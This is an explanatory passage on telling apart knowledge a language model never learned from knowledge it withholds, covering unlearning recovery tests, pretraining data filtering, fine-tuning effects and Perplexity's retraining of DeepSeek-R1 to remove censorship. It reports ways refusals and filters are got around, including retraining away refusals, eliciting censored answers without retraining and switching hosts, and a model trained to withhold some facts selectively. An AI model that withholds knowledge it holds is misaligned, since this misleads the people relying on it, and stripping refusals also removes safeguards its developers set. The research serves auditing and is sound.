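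recovery rate = unlearned model's held-out accuracy / original model's held-out accuracy

If the unlearned model scored 72% and the original 80%, the recovery rate would be 90%. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, so the methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

In this test, missing facts rarely looked like stored ones. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained a model on some of them. The model then identified at most 31.2% of the other people's birth years correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options.

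The opposite mistake, treating withheld knowledge as missing, is more likely. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birth years and then applied three unlearning methods, recovery rates were below 35% for two of them. Unlearning may have removed the information, or the test may have failed to recover it. The researchers warn that the test could fail if each hidden fact were stored in a different part of the model's weights. The test did work on a model they had trained to withhold some people's birth years but give others, raising accuracy on the withheld years from 35% to 83%.

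An auditor could list 100 details of the Velmar strike, such as the name of the ship in port, train a model on 80 of them and ask four-option questions about the other 20. Random guessing would get about 5 right, and 15 or more only about once in 260,000 attempts. But details of a real event are often connected, so a model trained on the fact that nine widows received pensions could make a good guess at the death toll. The auditor should therefore run the same test on an invented strike to see how many answers a model can guess from related details.

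### Models that never learned a subject

To test how retraining affects a real omission, researchers need models whose training data lacked a subject. Three teams built such models by filtering out biological or medical text, mainly to learn how to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, but none of them studied history.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on a hazardous area of biology from the training data. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. When the models had to score each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the missing subject. Their general knowledge was about as good as that of a model trained on everything.

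Further training the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the subject restored only part of the missing knowledge. The researchers also tested models that had learned the subject and then had that knowledge suppressed. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored the suppressed knowledge, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

That contrast suggests training the model on articles about other subjects, a simpler test than Deeb and Roger's because such articles can't supply or hint at the missing facts. If the model's answers about Velmar then became accurate, withheld knowledge would be the likely explanation. If they didn't, the auditor would still have to consider kinds of suppression that are harder to remove.

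In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from models' training data. Their most effective method kept each document but replaced the medical words and phrases with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as one trained on unfiltered data with about a 30th of the computing power. This suggests that models learn a good deal from medical passages in documents about other things. A censor who deleted every article on Velmar but missed the passing references might likewise leave a model with some information about it.

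Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without the medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. A developer can train a model to refuse questions on a subject it has hardly learned anything about, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model is withholding knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported a combination of filtering and suppression. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. For some models, they also interrupted pretraining every 50 steps with a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

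| How the team limited medical knowledge | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removed documents | 0.10 million |
| Removed documents, then applied unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Removed medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removed documents and suppressed the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million |

These results show that the amount of retraining a model needs can mislead an auditor trying to distinguish omission from suppression. With suppression added to filtering, the model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn as with filtering alone. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning took only about 1.5 times as many tokens after whole documents were removed as it did after unlearning.

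The figure for removing documents also looks surprisingly low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while the filter had removed roughly 4 billion. A set of papers that small can't contain most of the missing facts, and the model probably regained the vocabulary and style of medical writing first. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions, and even 305 million tokens didn't fully restore the answers. Similarly, a model trained on a few papers about Velmar might soon have low surprisal on accounts of the shooting but still be unable to answer questions about what happened.

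### R1 1776 and withheld knowledge

Perplexity's *R1 1776* is the best-known attempt to restore withheld knowledge. The company retrained DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and published the result the following month. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to find prompts about these topics in several languages, selected 40,000, and trained R1 on a factual answer to each and the reasoning behind it.

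Perplexity tested the new model on about 1,000 prompts. Human and AI judges rated all its answers uncensored, whereas the original had censored its answers to about 85% of sensitive questions. The new model's scores on language and mathematics tests were nearly the same as the original's.

An independent check supported the claim about refusals but raised doubts about accuracy. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. R1 1776 refused none of them and never gave a stock official answer. The study also got the original R1 to answer nearly 98% of the same prompts without retraining it. Two AI judges compared the models' answers to 600 prompts and rated the original R1 more accurate 58% and 62.5% of the time.

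In one example, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08. GPT-4.1, one of the judges, marked both claims as false. The percentages don't measure how often R1 1776 was wrong, because the judges only chose the better of two answers and can make mistakes.

The original model's answers are good evidence that it had stored much of this information. R1 1776's answers are weaker evidence, because Perplexity's training supplied facts on the same topics. A developer could run a held-out test by retraining on 240 of the topics and asking about the other 60.

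The correction worked less well in Chinese. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that R1 1776 treated most disputed topics with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still said that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times". A developer who tried 50 requests critical of the Chinese government also found that the model refused many of the Chinese versions, according to BusinessGhana's *AI’s answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. These tests were small, but they suggest that Perplexity's figure of 100% doesn't hold for every language. The figure also didn't hold for every version of the model, since Rager and colleagues found refusals in a compressed copy.

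The computational linguist Vagrant Gautam told reporters that models learn from much less criticism of the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. If that explains the difference, Perplexity removed many of the refusals but left the effects of one-sided training data. DeepSeek may also have trained R1 to give official answers in Chinese, and Perplexity's examples may not have undone that training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent but is more than a thin layer over a neutral model.

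### Supplying what the corpus lacked

If a model never learned about an event, the easiest way to supply the information is to put a document in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on their missing subject and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, but the suppressed ones often failed even with the answer in the prompt. Such a failure is therefore evidence that the subject was not simply omitted from the model's training data.

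Supplying a document can sometimes also get around a refusal. *R1dacted* reports no sign of censorship when the researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles from a Chinese censorship archive. But the document helps only within that conversation, and the user must already have it.

Web search can find documents for the user, but it can also bring their slant into the answer. Lin and Blachez (2026) audited 11 AI tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. When given typical prompts about 10 false pro-China claims, the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. If only the police account of Velmar is online in the local language, a search in that language will probably return it.

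Continued pretraining, in which the developer resumes next-word training on new documents, has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers this way with a few thousand government-scripted articles, so training on suppressed accounts might also shift a model's answers. The cost depends on the model. *R1dacted* notes that even post-training a model of R1's size, with nearly 700 billion parameters, is beyond most academic budgets.

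Developers can also fine-tune a model on questions and answers about the missing event. This needs less text but can damage other knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of facts it could already state and facts it never got right in repeated attempts. It learned the new facts much more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about other facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

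accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

In the formula, accuracy is the percentage of separate test questions that the model answers correctly. *K* is the share of the training set that consists of familiar facts the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for new facts. The formula gives an accuracy of 44.2% if the model learns a training set of only familiar facts, and 28.6% if it learns one of only new facts. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly helps them use those facts.

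*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach models new facts with much less damage to what they already know. The researchers trained smaller open-weight models on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 new facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak of 93%. Self-distillation, which penalises the model when its outputs move away from those of an earlier copy, reduced the drop to about 2 points. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

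Kaplan and colleagues also found that teaching a model new facts mainly causes errors about similar ones. Teaching it about invented places with city-like names caused errors about real cities, but teaching it up to a million facts about random codes caused almost none. Facts about Velmar would therefore be most likely to cause errors about other ports and strikes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which newly learned answers became more likely in irrelevant contexts, so the model might start mentioning Velmar in unrelated answers.

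Withheld knowledge may be safer to restore than missing knowledge, because the model doesn't have to learn new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model learned how to answer the questions but picked up just 1% of the new facts, and it still got 93% of the other familiar facts right. The same training could also help with diagnosis, because if it made a model describe Velmar accurately, the description would probably come from stored information. The study didn't test this on models trained to refuse.

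### Adding the Velmar shooting

Suppose a developer finds that its corpus contains nothing about Velmar and decides to add the event through continued pretraining. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer collects 40 documents, including the police statement, the union's inquiry, pages from the hospital's admissions book and a few foreign newspaper reports. Someone has to transcribe the inquiry from a photograph of the typescript. The developer includes the families' cassettes only if the families agree, since a community may have chosen not to share its stories.

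The developer should attribute contested claims, because combining the sources into one narrative would hide the dispute. For example, the developer could write that the police said the dockers fired first and that the union found no docker was armed. The hospital's record of eleven gunshot wounds is evidence of casualties but not of who started the shooting. The police version belongs in the documents even if the developer considers it false, because it is part of the history. But the two sides don't need equal space if the evidence for one is much stronger.

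No study gives a reliable number of documents needed to restore missing knowledge. The earlier work on word frequency suggests anything from about 20 to 1,000 joint mentions of two terms, depending on how one measures what the model learned. The developer could train three copies of the model, one each on 40, 400 and 4,000 documents, rewording the originals to make the larger sets, and keep the smallest set that works. People should check the rewordings, because the model could learn an invented detail that appeared in hundreds of them.

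Before training, the developer removes ten facts, such as the ship's name, from every document. It also trains a control copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text. It then checks the following:

| Questions | Result the developer wants |
|---|---|
| Facts in the new documents, asked in new words and other languages | Right in the corrected copy, wrong in the control |
| The ten facts it removed | Wrong in both copies |
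| Who fired first | Both accounts, with their sources |
| Strikes in other ports | As accurate as before |
| Shootings that never happened | No more invented details than before |

If the corrected copy states several of the ten removed facts, the developer should check whether the new documents leaked them. If there were no leaks, the event may not have been absent from the original training data. If the control copy also states the facts, unrelated training may have revived withheld knowledge. After these checks, the developer can put the ten facts back in the documents and train the final version.

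### Whose selection?

Someone still has to choose the new documents, so critics can object that a correction just replaces one selection with another. A blog post, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), makes this objection to Perplexity's model, whose name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The name doesn't show that the model's answers favour the United States, but an auditor could test for this by asking equally awkward questions about American history.

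Perplexity has made the objection harder to answer. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company hasn't disclosed its exact sources for the new answers, so outsiders can't see whose accounts it used.

An Indian version of R1 is a clearer example of one restriction replacing another. China Media Project's *DeepSeek’s Democratic Deficit* (2025) reports that the technology company Ola appeared to have adapted the model. This version answered questions about China that the Chinese version refuses, but refused questions critical of India's government.

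Leaving a censored corpus alone preserves the censor's choices, though critics are right that every correction involves choices too. A developer can make its own choices easier to challenge by adding documents without deleting any, attributing disputed claims and publishing a list of the additions. Historians could then point out missing or forged sources. These measures work better for facts than for emphasis. A published list of sources wouldn't settle how much of an answer about the Haitian Revolution should concern the rebels' own programme, which is the kind of question Trouillot raised.

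### Who can apply each remedy

| Remedy | Ordinary user | Holder of open weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a document or use web search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a filter around the model | Only by finding another host | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model to stop refusing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add facts by continued pretraining or fine-tuning | No | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes |
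| Restore text to the original corpus and pretrain again | No | No | Yes |

Users can switch to another host only with open-weight models, and the results vary. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from the other models, most of them Western, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. But China Media Project found that a version hosted by Nvidia still repeated official positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. A user who switches hosts may avoid a filter but still get a slanted answer.

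People who correct someone else's model also have to repeat the work when a new version comes out. In May 2025, DeepSeek replaced R1 with a version that was more restricted in Chinese. The share of complete answers to 50 sensitive questions in Chinese fell from 30% to 2%, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). Perplexity's retrained model, R1 1776, remained available, but the retraining didn't affect DeepSeek's new version.
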